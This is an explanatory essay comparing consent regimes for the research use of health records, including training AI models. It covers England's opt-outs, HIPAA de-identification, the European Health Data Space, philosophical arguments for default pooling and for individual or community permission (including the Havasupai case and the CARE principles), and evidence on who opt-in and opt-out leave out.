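In April 2025, the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, announced up to £600 million for the Health Data Research Service, which is meant to give researchers a single point of access to NHS data. According to medConfidential, it was still undecided in March 2026 whether the service would use the records of people who have opted out. The group expects ministers to decide and wants the service to refuse such records even where the present rules would permit their use.

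Its main argument is that so few people opt out that leaving them out should not make a sound project fail. Whether it would depends on who those people are as well as how many there are. If the data met the standard for removing identifying details, the existing policy would not require the service to exclude people who had opted out, so the campaigners are asking for a stronger opt-out than patients have now.

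### Removing identifiers in the United States

The main American privacy law for health records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule binds insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the contractors who handle records for them. If Ana lived in Ohio, her hospital would normally need her signed authorisation, or a waiver from a review board, before it gave her identifiable record to a company for research. The rule no longer applies to the record once the hospital has removed the identifiers in one of two prescribed ways.

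Under the first, called Safe Harbor, the hospital deletes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone and record numbers, exact dates apart from the year, ages above 89, and most places smaller than a state. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Safe Harbor is a poor fit for a model that learns from the order and timing of events, because Ana's A1c result and the diagnosis two weeks later would both show only the year.

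Under the second, an expert in statistical methods determines that the risk of identification is very small and documents why. This allows data holders to keep more of the timing, for instance by shifting all of one patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the gaps between them.

The hospital may also attach a code that lets it match the records to patients again, as long as the code is not derived from information about the patients and the hospital does not disclose how to reverse it. These records count as de-identified in the United States, but in Europe they would remain personal data, at least for the hospital.

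HIPAA gives Ana no right to refuse. She can ask the hospital to restrict some uses of her identifiable record, but it can usually decline. She has no say over de-identified copies, which the hospital may share or sell. A health system can offer an opt-out voluntarily.

The rules on research add little protection. The Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people, applies to records only if the researchers can identify the patients, so it requires neither consent nor ethical review for a project on de-identified records. If researchers want identifiable records, a review board can waive consent when the risk to patients is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. HIPAA also has an intermediate category, the limited data set, which keeps dates and towns but drops names and most other direct identifiers. The recipient must sign an agreement on how it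 will use the data. A hospital may also use identifiable records without authorisation to improve its own services, which could include training a model for its own wards.

Epic developed Cosmos under these rules. The health systems that use Epic's software choose whether to contribute, and the law does not require them to ask their patients. Cosmos includes more than 300 million patients, which is not far below the population of the United States, but this does not mean that nearly every American is included. The records go back years, so some of those patients have since died, and the total counts someone seen once the same as someone with a full history.

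Cosmos is missing people who get no care and people whose hospitals and clinics use another company's software or have not joined. No one is missing because they exercised a legal right to refuse. Epic sells mainly to large health systems, so patients of small independent practices and rural hospitals are probably underrepresented.

| Regime | Default | Right to refuse | Main exceptions | People likely to be missing |
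|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR research exemption | No use of health data without consent or a law that allows the research | Objection, which researchers can sometimes reject | National law decides when research can go ahead without consent | People who do not consent, in countries that require it; successful objectors |
| Netherlands | Consent first | Refuse or ignore the request; object where researchers need not ask | Undue burden on the patient; asking is too much for the provider; low or selective response | People who refuse or never answer; objectors |
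| England | Use without consent once approved, unless the patient opts out | Type 1 opt-out at the GP practice; National Data Opt-Out for research and planning | Direct care; specific consent; infectious disease; ministerial exemption; removal of identifying details | People who opt out, where the opt-out applies |
| United States | Free use once identifiers are removed | None under HIPAA for de-identified data | Identifiable records need authorisation, a waiver or another legal ground | People without care; patients of providers outside the pool |
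| European Health Data Space, from 2029 | Use under a permit, unless the patient opts out | Opt-out under Article 71, for future permits | National override for certain public tasks; records that nobody can match to the patient | People who opt out; patients seen only by very small providers |

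## The case for pooling records by default

Under the European Health Data Space and much of England's system, researchers may use a patient's record unless the patient objects. Supporters of this default think it is fairer to patients than asking each one first. The European Commission's original proposal, in May 2022, went further and gave patients no right to opt out of secondary use. Many organisations that run or use health databases take a similar view, and several philosophers have developed the moral case. They do not all defend the same rule, and some of their arguments support less than the European law allows.

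### What patients owe one another

When Ana's doctor prescribes metformin, he relies on what researchers learned from thousands of earlier patients. The argument from reciprocity runs as follows:

1. Ana's care depends on knowledge that came from other patients.
2. Anyone who benefits from a common effort owes a similar contribution, if it costs her little.
3. Letting researchers use her existing record costs her little.
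4. So Ana owes other patients the use of her record, and researchers need not ask her for it.

In *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, Ballantyne and Schaefer (2018) treat fairness of this kind as one of three possible grounds for a duty to take part. The others are the duty to prevent serious suffering when doing so requires little sacrifice, and a citizen's responsibility to support public goods such as medical knowledge. They would not force anyone into a drug trial, because it interferes with the person's body. But they think the duty outweighs a patient's loss of control over their records, since reading a record involves no such interference. In many countries an ethics committee can waive consent only if asking would be impracticable. Ballantyne and Schaefer would drop that condition for records from public health systems and require researchers to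 show that the study serves the public good.

Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2013. In their ethical framework for a learning health care system, which studies its own routine care to improve it, patients have an obligation to contribute, as do doctors and hospitals.

People do not benefit equally from research, so perhaps they do not all owe the same. Ballantyne and Schaefer reply that nearly everyone gains from vaccination and clean water, and that citizens serve on juries no matter how little they have used the courts. They also argue that patients who receive more care leave more data, so contributions roughly match benefits. This last argument is less convincing, since Ana's record might be long only because her doctors took years to find out what was wrong.

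A more serious difficulty is that she owes her debt to other patients, but a company may use her record. *A solidarity paradox*, a study of Finland, found that supporters of secondary use present it as a continuation of the national registers to which Finns have long contributed. Yet nobody has explained how the state would share out the wealth that companies now make from the data.

Ballantyne and Schaefer largely accept the point. Under their test, sponsors may not censor publications, and nobody may patent or commercialise the results. The company with the heart-attack model would fail the test if it planned to sell the model, but it could still get a European data permit. Their argument therefore does not justify the commercial part of the European system. A company that sells patients a good product also helps them if they or their health systems can afford it, but a data permit sets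 no condition on price.

Barbara Prainsack and Alena Buyx start from solidarity instead of debt. They define solidarity as a commitment, carried out in practice, to bear costs for people one recognises as similar in some relevant respect, and *Global Health Solidarity* (2025) adopts this definition. Ana might share her record because she and a stranger both have diabetes, whether or not she has gained anything from research. *Thinking ethical and regulatory frameworks in medicine from the perspective of solidarity* (Prainsack and Buyx, 2016) applies the idea to the use of personal data.

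Prainsack's group has since developed it into a policy called data solidarity. According to the University of Vienna's *What is Data Solidarity*, governments should make data use easier where it creates significant public value, prevent or mitigate harm, and return a growing share of commercial profits to the public. The University of Cape Town's *What is Data Solidarity?* (2025) lists data taxes, benefit-sharing agreements and reinvestment in public services as ways to return those profits. The European regulation lets authorities charge fees for handling data but has no scheme for sharing profits. Prainsack's group therefore supports only part of the case for pooling by default.

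### From useful to owed

Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, base their argument on a duty to help others, not on past benefits. They start from the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom a passer-by ought to save even if it muddies his clothes. They argue that a person ought to help when doing so burdens them little and benefits someone else greatly. The same applies to groups, so if everyone could end a blood shortage by posting a few millilitres of blood, everyone should. Sharing a record takes no effort, so the only burden they count is the risk to privacy.

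Ploug (2020) objects in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* that this turns a duty to rescue people from harm into a duty to provide any large benefit. By that rule, he writes, he would have to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child happily bathing in the pond. Research also differs from rescue because its results are uncertain. Many studies find nothing new, and many findings never reach a clinic. Ana might prevent more harm by giving blood or donating to famine relief.

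Ploug concludes that a patient has at most an imperfect duty to help others, meaning that she should help but may choose how. He thinks health data differ from the taxes governments make people pay, because a health record is personal and contributes directly to a particular piece of research, whereas money reveals nothing about the taxpayer and can be spent on anything.

This is a strong objection to the claim that Ana wrongs someone by refusing. Ballantyne and Schaefer do not answer it, since they take the duty from earlier writers and say they will not defend it. But a default does not require so strict a duty. A government that includes Ana's record unless she refuses can assume that most people are willing to help and still leave the choice to her. The objection is therefore much stronger against compulsory pooling than against pooling with an opt-out. Ploug insists on an informed choice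 but leaves open which model of consent should provide it.

### Who goes missing when researchers ask first

The next argument is about fairness to the patients on whom doctors will use the models:

1. When researchers ask first, poorer and less educated people are less likely to end up in the data.
2. A model trained on few records from a group tends to work worse for that group.
3. A rule that predictably worsens care for disadvantaged people is unfair, even if everyone chose freely.
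4. So asking first is unfair, because the consent rule itself produces biased models.

Leo Celi, a researcher who builds open medical databases, argues in the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Risks of Sharing De-Identified Health Care Data for Research Purposes Are Low* (2022) that debates about privacy leave out the people who are missing from the data, and that others decide for them that their records need protection. Ballantyne and Schaefer likewise argue that anyone who cares about fairness should reject an opt-in model that widens inequality.

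The evidence for the first premise is less clear-cut than the argument suggests. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a review which found that people who consented differed from those who did not in education, income, race, age, sex and health, but the differences were unpredictable. This supports the claim that consent distorts the data, but not that it always excludes poor people.

Ploug adds that such differences do not always change a study's results, and that statisticians can correct for some of them. Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply that nobody can observe what happened to the people who refused, so any correction is partly guesswork.

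Ploug's deeper objection is that the usefulness of a better sample does not oblige Ana to be in it. In his view, consent bias can strengthen the case for compulsory participation only if she already has a duty to participate. The best reply is probably that the duty falls on the health ministry rather than Ana, because the ministry owes all its patients decent care and chooses the rule that determines who will be missing from the sample. But this reply also counts against opt-outs, since refusals leave gaps too.

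### Controlling uses instead of asking

Many supporters also doubt that consent protects people:

1. Patients come to harm when someone steals, leaks or misuses their records.
2. The hospital keeps Ana's record whether or not she agrees to research, so her refusal leaves most of the risk in place.
3. An authority that checks purposes, restricts access and punishes misuse can reduce the risk for everyone.
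4. So governments should control purposes and access instead of relying on each patient's permission.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues used American government figures to estimate that breaches at healthcare providers exposed the records of about 0.02 percent of people a year. They excluded firms that supply data management and records software, which accounted for most of the exposed records, because those firms did not carry out health research. Including them would raise the estimate to about 0.3 percent. The reason for excluding them is weaker now that Epic, one such firm, runs Cosmos, a database of patient records used for research.

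Theft from storage may be a much larger problem than these estimates imply. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported that, over the period Celi and his colleagues studied, thieves took the health records of nearly 100 million people from supposedly secure systems. This supports the second premise, although every new copy of a record gives thieves another target. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recognise this risk and discuss systems that keep records at hospitals and clinics and let researchers send queries to them.

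They would let minimal-risk research go ahead without consent but normally ask patients when the risk is higher, for example when a disease is so rare that people could recognise them. A national authority could make exceptions if asking was impracticable and the benefits were very large. The European system borrows much of this approach, with its permits, secure processing environments and prohibited uses, but its opt-out does not vary with risk.

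The argument's main weakness is its first premise, because research can harm people even when nobody leaks or misuses their data. Ploug gives the example of a study that found people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost society about €1,400 more a year in healthcare than the average person. Such a finding could add to the stigma of obesity. An ethics committee may not know which studies Ana would object to for reasons like this.

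Privacy concerns also lead some patients to withhold information from healthcare staff (12 to 15 percent in surveys Ploug cites). This harms their care and makes the records less accurate for everyone.

Some supporters have changed their proposals to deal with such harms. Smedinga, Ballantyne and Schaefer, in *Why de-identified data sharing for research should be in the public interest*, want government-funded platforms to apply a public interest test even where the law does not require one, so that they can reject research likely to stigmatise a marginalised group. A European health data access body has less freedom to refuse. According to the University of Cape Town, Prainsack favours institutions that would help people harmed by data use without requiring proof that anyone broke the law.

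### What developers use without a public pool

The last argument compares a public pool with what developers would do otherwise:

1. Companies will train health models whether or not there is a public pool.
2. Without one, they will use whatever data they hold or can buy, often from a few hospitals or rich countries.
3. Models trained on narrow data will serve many patients poorly.
4. A public pool can offer broader data and attach conditions to its use.
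5. So governments should create one and include records by default.

Cervera de la Cruz, Hazel and colleagues (2026), in *Driving AI Health Innovation through the European Health Data Space*, describe limited access to diverse datasets as one of the most significant barriers to AI in healthcare. They expect the Data Space to give developers larger and more varied data. Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues make a similar argument globally in *Global healthcare fairness*, warning that restrictions on data sharing will shut poorer countries out of medical databases and deepen the existing bias towards rich ones.

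Europe already has a smaller public pool of this kind. Cancer Image Europe, an EU-funded network, has collected more than 60 million images from over 150,000 patients, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Can we balance AI innovation in healthcare with data privacy* (2026). Researchers can train and test models on the images, and companies can use them to validate products before seeking approval.

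For some supporters, the European economy matters as much as the quality of the models. The European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies' *The European Health Data Space moves European competitiveness from myth to market* (October 2026) presents the data space as the foundation for European leadership in health data, including AI. The EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, links it to a single market for data and to Europe's control over its own data. These may be good reasons for a government to build a pool, but they give Ana little reason to feel that she owes it her record, and they make the objection about private profit harder to answer.

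Companies are sometimes less willing to contribute data than to use it. Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues report that the US Chamber of Commerce wanted the European system to allow international data exchange but strongly opposed making companies share their own datasets. EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, welcomed the regulation but wanted clearer rules on the opt-out and on data containing trade secrets.

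The step from a public pool to inclusion by default also depends on the argument about consent bias, because a government could build a pool and still ask people first, as UK Biobank does. A public pool does not stop companies from buying data elsewhere, so it can improve the models only if developers choose to use it. The European pool will hold the records of people treated in Europe, so it will do little for the poorer countries that concern Seastedt and colleagues.

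### Whether anyone may refuse

Supporters of pooling disagree about whether patients should be able to opt out. Ballantyne and Schaefer would include people who don't want to take part if the research passes their public good test. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would do the same for research with minimal risk. Both groups think the duty is strong enough, and the burden light enough, to override a refusal.

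Others defend the opt-out because pooling depends on trust. A patient forum run by BBMRI-ERIC, a European network of biobanks, concluded that patients are generally very open to sharing data if they trust the system. It argued that losing their trust would be a far greater burden on society than building a simple and fair way to refuse. Ballantyne and Schaefer regard public trust as the biggest obstacle to their own proposal. They point to care.data, an English programme to widen access to clinical records, which the authorities shelved after a public backlash. They recommend legislating after open debate and keeping public registers of approved studies. Against the opt-out, the Belgian Health Data Agency's *Opting-out from secondary use of personal electronic health data* raises the same concern about biased data as Misek and colleagues, and adds that national differences could undermine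 a common European system.

EU governments had the same disagreement. In March 2024, negotiators for the governments and the European Parliament agreed that people in every country would be able to opt out of secondary use, with exceptions for certain public purposes, according to a note by the Council of the European Union. The governments approved the regulation on 21 January 2025, with only Denmark and Finland voting against. Their reasons, recorded in the Council's *Draft Minutes* (2025), went well beyond the opt-out.

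Denmark objected to the opt-out. It thought the final text failed to balance individual rights against common interests, and regretted that the model did not do more to protect healthcare and research. It also worried about the cost. Finland did not reject opt-outs in principle, but it called the article "unnecessarily complicated" and said it left unclear who could use the exceptions. It also complained about the expense and about new procedures that might reverse progress in countries whose systems already worked well. It feared the European system might go unused.

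Estonia voted for the regulation but made the clearest case against a compulsory opt-out. It argued that a general opt-out risked "eroding the quality and completeness of datasets" without making the data more secure, since the GDPR and the regulation's other safeguards already protected patients. It did not predict mass refusals, and it wanted each country to decide whether to offer an opt-out. Greece, which also voted in favour, shared the criticism of the mandatory opt-out.

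Estonia also asked the EU not to treat the opt-out as a precedent for data pools in other sectors, and recorded its view that countries remain free to make their own rules for research outside the European Health Data Space.

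## The case for permission first, from individuals or communities

Denmark and Estonia thought the European opt-out went too far. Other critics object that it still lets researchers use the record of anyone who says nothing. Some want researchers to ask each patient first. Others want them to ask the patients' community, such as an Indigenous people, because a study can harm a whole group, including members who refused to take part. The two demands often appear together, but they rest on different arguments, and a developer could meet one without meeting the other.

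### What patients tell their doctors

Ana tells her doctor that she has started drinking in the evenings because he needs to know and she expects him to use the information only to treat her. The case for individual permission starts from this expectation. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the standard account of it, a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. In this theory, people respect privacy when they pass on information about themselves or others according to the norms of the setting it comes from, so privacy does not require secrecy. Nissenbaum describes every such flow of information by five features.

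| Feature | Ana talks to her doctor | The company trains its heart-attack model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana | Ana, under a code |
| Sender | Ana | The hospital, through the access body |
| Recipient | Her doctor | The company's developers |
| Type of information | Symptoms, habits, test results | Coded diagnoses, results and prescriptions |
| Condition on passing it on | In confidence | Under a data permit, unless she has opted out |

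Only the subject stays the same. Removing Ana's name makes it harder for the developers to recognise her, but they are still strangers with a purpose of their own. Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded that the theory needs a sixth feature, the use of the information. That would matter if the hospital trained a model on its own records, because the data would stay in the hospital and only the use would be new.

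Nissenbaum presumes that a flow of information that breaks a settled norm is wrong, then tests that presumption by comparing the old practice with the new one. The comparison considers whose interests each practice serves, how each affects values such as autonomy and fairness, and how each fits the purposes of healthcare. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, switch doctors or avoid care, endangering themselves and others. The surveys of withheld information that Ploug cites suggest that some do. But those patients were worried about the privacy of their records in general, so the figures don't measure how many would withhold information because of AI training.

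Contextual integrity does not always require researchers to ask permission. Consent is one of many possible conditions for sharing information, and Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may sometimes pass information to public health officials against a patient's wishes, for instance to contain a disease. A supporter of pooling could use the same theory to argue that research serves healthcare and that a permit is a suitable condition. The theory puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to change existing practice, but people disagree about what that practice is. In Finland, where national registers have long supplied researchers with data, it may already include research.

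### Silence, and models that outlast a study

Supporters of individual permission therefore need a further argument, which is that silence is not clear evidence of agreement. If Ana does not opt out, she may be glad to help, or she may never have opened the letter. *Meta-consent for the secondary use of health data* (Cumyn, Barton and colleagues, 2021) describes a focus group in Quebec in which one woman wondered whether she could insist on being asked and have her silence count as a no. *Giving something back* (Stockdale, Cassell and Ford, 2019) found that people in Britain and Ireland are often willing to share their records, but rarely without conditions. When a patient stays silent, researchers also don't learn what conditions she would have set.

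Silence doesn't show whether a patient would agree or refuse. An opt-in system treats it as refusal and leaves out people who would have agreed, while an opt-out system includes people who would have objected. Someone who thinks that patients spoke in confidence will regard including objectors as the worse mistake.

Training makes that mistake harder to correct. Rozenblit, Labkoff and Safran (2026) point out in *From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship* that a traditional study ends with findings about a particular sample, while training produces a model that a company can sell worldwide and that may influence the care of every patient doctors use it on. They ask who is responsible for a model built on data from five health systems and used in fifty. Deleting Ana's record after training is simple, but removing its influence from the model weights is not, so her permission matters much more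 before training than after it.

Rozenblit and colleagues want documentation of where the training data came from, tests at other hospitals, continued monitoring, and someone who remains accountable for the model as long as doctors use it. They do not conclude that developers must ask every patient for permission. Their argument shows that training differs from older kinds of research, so a patient who once agreed to "research" may not have agreed to training, but it does not rule out an authority deciding on her behalf.

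Ploug argues that no authority can decide for patients whether their health data should be used. Patients differ in how much they mind a risk and which causes they want to support, and an ethics committee does not know these preferences. He still wants committees to reject studies whose dangers patients might overlook, so a developer would need approval from both the patient and the committee.

### Choosing how to be asked

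If every project needed its own permission, Ana might receive several requests a month. She would probably start to accept or refuse them without reading, which Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, call routinisation. Consent given out of habit no longer protects anyone. Their solution is meta-consent, in which people decide in advance how they want to be asked. For each type of data or research, a person picks one of four options:

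- specific consent, where researchers ask her about every project;
- broad consent, where she agrees to a whole category of research;
- blanket consent, where she agrees to everything;
- blanket refusal.

Ana could let public researchers use her hospital record freely but require companies to ask each time. She could change these choices whenever she liked, and the system would remind her to review them.

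In 2016 Ploug and Holm invited a representative sample of 1,000 Danish adults to try the idea in a smartphone app, and 221 did. Another 188 had no smartphone or tablet. Half of the participants finished in under four and a half minutes. For research by private companies, 62 percent wanted to be asked every time, compared with 30 percent for public research. No more than about 4 percent refused any type of research outright. The participants were somewhat better educated than average and knew that their choices had no effect, so the test shows that willing people can use such an app.

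If 100,000 patients made the same choices as the Danish users, a company could use the records of about 34,000 at once, provided its project fitted the categories they had accepted. It would have to write to 62,000 others, many of whom would not reply. Ploug and Holm concede that this could lead to consent bias.

They also propose broad consent as the default for people who never open the app. Cumyn and colleagues asked 63 people in eight focus groups about this default. Most accepted it if they could change the setting, but many were uncomfortable with applying it to companies. Some preferred to leave the decision to their family doctor, and participants with less education worried that people unused to computers could not manage an online system. For anyone who does not respond, meta-consent is therefore an opt-out system with more choices. It keeps more people in the data but gives up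 the principle that silence is not agreement.

Dynamic consent, a related design, keeps researchers and participants in contact online. According to *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, which describes both designs, participants can agree to some activities, decline others or pause their involvement. Dynamic consent suits a cohort of volunteers better than a country's hospital records, since most patients never signed up for research.

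Both designs depend on people knowing roughly what they are choosing. *Ethical Issues in Consent for the Reuse of Data* reports the objection that nobody can foresee how machine learning will use a record. Ploug and Holm reply that general information is enough for many people, and that the rest can ask to decide case by case. The categories of research people choose between may be a bigger problem. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* gives the example of a participant who agrees to cancer research but refuses diabetes research. A model like Comet learns to predict every kind of event in a record, so it would fall under both categories.

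Campaigners at medConfidential want a stronger opt-out for England and one public register of every use of health data. They blame the collapse of Foresight, an AI project that used NHS data, partly on the lack of any public record of it before it was announced.

### What one refusal cannot prevent

All these designs let Ana decide about her own record, but not about what a model will conclude about people like her. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this the "tyranny of the minority". Their example is the American retailer Target, which used the purchases of customers who had signed up for its baby shower registry to work out which products pregnant women tend to buy, then looked for the same pattern among all its other customers. The more representative the people who agree are, the less refusing protects everyone else from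 such inferences.

Suppose Ana lives in a harbour district where 10,000 people have diabetes, and she and 499 others opt out. A developer trains a model on the remaining 9,500 to predict which patients will stop taking metformin within a year. Among them, 3,800 (40 percent) stopped, compared with 20 percent of patients elsewhere. Ana's clinic has only a few glucose sensors and offers them to patients whose predicted risk of stopping is below 30 percent. Ana has just begun treatment, so her record holds little besides her address. The model therefore puts her risk at 40 percent, and she gets no sensor, although she will take every tablet.

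Her opt-out does not help, because the clinic is using her current record for her own care. Keeping her record out of the training data made no difference either, since including it would have made the figure 3,800 out of 9,501, which is still 40 percent. Even if all 500 people who refused always took their tablets, including them would have lowered the figure only to 38 percent. An opt-in would not have helped her, because if 3,000 typical residents had agreed, the model would have learned the same 40 percent from them.

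Removing names does not solve this, because the developer needs only each patient's group. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* warns that samples without names can still lead to stigma when researchers keep the group label. Comet receives each patient's race at the start of their history, so it could learn a different forecast for each race without identifying anyone.

It is less clear that the district should therefore have a veto over training. A rule against using addresses to allocate sensors might have protected Ana while leaving the model available for better uses. If the clinic had used the same forecast to decide whom a nurse should phone, the harbour district would have received more calls, and a collective refusal to allow training would have prevented them. The example supports control over how a clinic uses a model at least as strongly as control over the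 data.

Some harms, however, come from a study's findings. Denmark set up a registry of circumcisions, and Ploug and Holm, in *Informed consent and registry-based research*, argue that research on religious circumcision could stigmatise people no matter how the data were first recorded. They want researchers to ask for consent for such studies. But even if a few hundred families agreed, the conclusions would still be about everyone who shares their religion.

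### The Havasupai case

The best-known example of such a harm involved blood samples from the Havasupai, a small tribe whose reservation lies within the Grand Canyon. Many Havasupai have diabetes. In 1989 members of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to help find out why, according to *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*. He brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow. The tribal council authorised a study of diabetes in May 1990, and researchers collected blood until 1994, from about 400 people by most accounts.

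Researchers found no genetic link to diabetes and went on to use the samples in studies of schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of these other uses in 2003 at a dissertation presentation.

The consent form described the research as studying "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", which could cover schizophrenia but hardly migration. The *Perspective* reports that all the participants signed it, whereas *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* holds that the researchers sought no written consent and mentioned only diabetes. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* records that the university's ethics board had approved research on schizophrenia as well as diabetes. Although the project had a council's approval, an ethics board's approval and at least some form of individual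 consent, most of the people who gave blood did not know what it was for.

The tribe and dozens of its members sued. A federal judge dismissed several claims, including lack of informed consent, and a state court dismissed the rest because the plaintiffs had not followed the rules for notifying a public body of a claim. The Arizona Court of Appeals, in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), reversed the state court's decision on the notice issue. In April 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the samples, according to Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*. Markow denied wrongdoing. The settlement set no legal precedent on consent.

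One harm relevant to pooled records came from a student's thesis, which used the blood samples to argue that the Havasupai's ancestors had come from Asia. The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* reported that Havasupai tradition places the tribe's origin in the canyon, and that this is the basis of their claim to be its guardians. The thesis was therefore about every Havasupai, including those who never gave blood, and an outside regulator might have seen no danger in it. That is the strongest reason for giving the community a say before the research begins.

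The other harm was to members' medical care. Bommersbach, a journalist, met a woman who had stopped going to the village clinic because researchers had drawn her blood there. The tribe's lawyers wrote that many members were afraid to seek medical attention, though a judge noted that the lawyers' letters did not identify those members, according to Phoenix New Times' *Court Ruling on Havasupai Blood Case Good News for Tiny Tribe*. Nobody seems to have measured how many members avoided care.

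### The CARE principles

Indigenous groups have since developed general standards for data about them. The best known are the CARE principles, which GIDA, an international network for Indigenous data governance, drew up in 2018. They complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *Biomedical Data Repository Concepts and Management Principles* explains what they mean for an organisation that holds health data:

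- **Collective benefit.** The data should serve the people they describe.
- **Authority to control.** The community has a right to govern its data, including a part in decisions about access.
- **Responsibility.** Those who hold the data should build respectful relationships and invest in the community's own ability to use them.
- **Ethics.** They should minimise harm and maximise benefit, with the community represented, and take future uses into account.

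Authority to control is the principle that requires permission. *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* derives it from the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and applies it to data about Indigenous individuals, their people as a whole, and their land and resources. If Ana were Havasupai, her record would be both hers and the tribe's.

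The principles bind nobody until someone turns them into rules. *Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles* looks to tribal research codes, which set a tribe's conditions for researchers. But *Extending the CARE Principles from tribal research policies to benefit sharing* found that the documents it examined lacked explicit requirements on sharing benefits in line with Indigenous world views. *Open science in Sámi research* describes a network formed in June 2021 to adapt the principles for Sápmi, the Sámi homeland. Part of Sápmi lies in Finland and Sweden, where the European Health Data Space will apply. The checks an access body must make before granting a permit do not include asking the Sámi, although a country could presumably add this to its ethical assessment.

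### Objections

Opt-in samples may be biased. Ploug answers that anyone who wants to drop consent for this reason must show that bias is likely in their particular project, and that the distorted result is likely to reach clinics and cause significant harm. This is a fair demand for a single study, which may never affect anyone's treatment. It is less convincing for a prediction model, because developers build it for use on patients, including those who never answered the request. *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?* points out that researchers who expect a biased sample can still ask for consent, even if they can no longer get a valid answer to their research question. Supporters of individual permission have to accept that some models will then be worse, or not worth building. Some patients would not accept this. In the focus groups behind *Let's get the best quality research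 we can*, one participant suggested avoiding consent altogether after learning about selection bias.

Community permission is difficult because it is not always clear who may give it. American tribes have governments, and *Conducting Research with Tribal Communities* treats them as sovereign in research too. The diabetic residents of a harbour district have no council, and neither do people with schizophrenia. A patients' association could speak for its members, but they are probably not typical of everyone with the disease. Even a recognised body's permission is not enough if researchers do not tell it what could go wrong. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities* reviewed 38 guidelines and found that many stated general aims, such as protecting the community from harm, without saying how to achieve them.

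A community's refusal also binds members who want to take part. The Navajo Nation adopted a moratorium on genetic research before the Havasupai discovered what had happened to their samples. *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, which describes itself as the first survey of Navajo views on the subject, identifies research on how genes affect the response to drugs as promising. It cautions that its results do not represent the whole tribe. A Navajo patient who hopes to benefit from such research may have no way to contribute her data at home. One defence is that elected governments overrule their citizens on many matters, and members can vote against the council. That defence works for a tribe with elections but is much weaker for a religious or patient group with unelected leaders.

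Communities could limit this drawback by having a council approve projects one at a time and then letting each member decide whether to take part. Members could refuse a project the council had accepted, but could not join one it had rejected.

### What a developer would have to do

Under individual permission, the company with the heart-attack model could not get data just by applying for it. Since the company never learns who the patients are, the hospital or the access body would have to write to them, stating what the model will predict, who will use it and whether the company plans to sell it. Patients who chose specific consent would need another letter if the company later changed the training target, say from heart attacks to costs. The access body would have to record what each patient agreed to and remove any records their consent does not cover. Meta-consent would reduce the number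 of letters, and the default for people who had made no choice would determine most of the dataset.

Under community permission, the company would need an agreement with a recognised body before training. Following the CARE principles, that body would take part in decisions about access and could expect a benefit for its people, perhaps free use of the model in their clinics. The company would also have to record where the data came from and what the community had allowed, and pass that record on with the data. Extending the record to the finished model would be a further step, close to what Rozenblit and colleagues propose.

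The company would first have to know whose data it had. Health records often do not show whether a patient is Sámi, so honouring a Sámi decision could mean adding that label to thousands of files. The access body could then leave those records out, but anyone who could see the label could also draw conclusions about the Sámi as a group.

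## How much opt-outs change who is in the data

Estonia warned that a general opt-out would erode health datasets. Supporters of individual permission accept that asking people first also leaves some of them out. In an interview study, *The European Health Data Space* (2026), many participants expected Europe's opt-out system to make data more representative as long as most people did not opt out. The best evidence on how many people refuse, and who they are, comes from a review of consent studies and from England, which has published opt-out figures since 2016.

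### Opt-in and opt-out compared

In a 2023 review, de Man and colleagues found 15 studies in which researchers had asked people about reusing their routine health records and counted the answers. Thirteen used opt-in, one used opt-out, and only one compared the two.

Berry and colleagues ran that comparison in South Australia, where they wanted to link children's vaccination records to hospital records to look for side effects. They wrote to 1,129 women who had recently given birth at one hospital, randomly assigning each to receive one of two letters. One letter asked for permission, and 120 of 564 mothers gave it (21.3 percent). The other said the researchers would link the records unless the mother objected. Only 25 of 565 did, so 95.6 percent of the children stayed in. For about three-quarters of these families, who would not have replied to either letter, inclusion in the data would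 have depended on which one they received.

The mothers who opted in also differed from the rest. Those with a university education were 3.4 times as likely to agree as those who had left school by about 16, and mothers aged 40 or over were about four times as likely as those under 25. If equal numbers from the two educational groups were asked, the early school-leavers would make up only 23 percent of those who agreed. Under opt-out, the researchers found no significant differences in age, education or income, though boys were slightly less likely to be included. But only 25 mothers refused, so they could have differed considerably from the others without the difference reaching statistical significance.

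Across the 13 studies that used only opt-in, 84 percent of people agreed, which seems to contradict the Australian result. But rates in individual studies ranged from 18.6 to 99 percent, and 46 percent of the people came from one American telephone survey about children's vaccinations. How researchers asked made a great difference. In a British study of stroke patients, hospital staff made most of the requests in person, and 1,050 of 1,061 patients agreed. When an American health plan wrote to its members about a study of painkillers, 26 of 140 agreed, despite a second letter and a phone call. Overall, 57 percent of people agreed when asked by post, and 90 percent agreed when asked during registration or intake.

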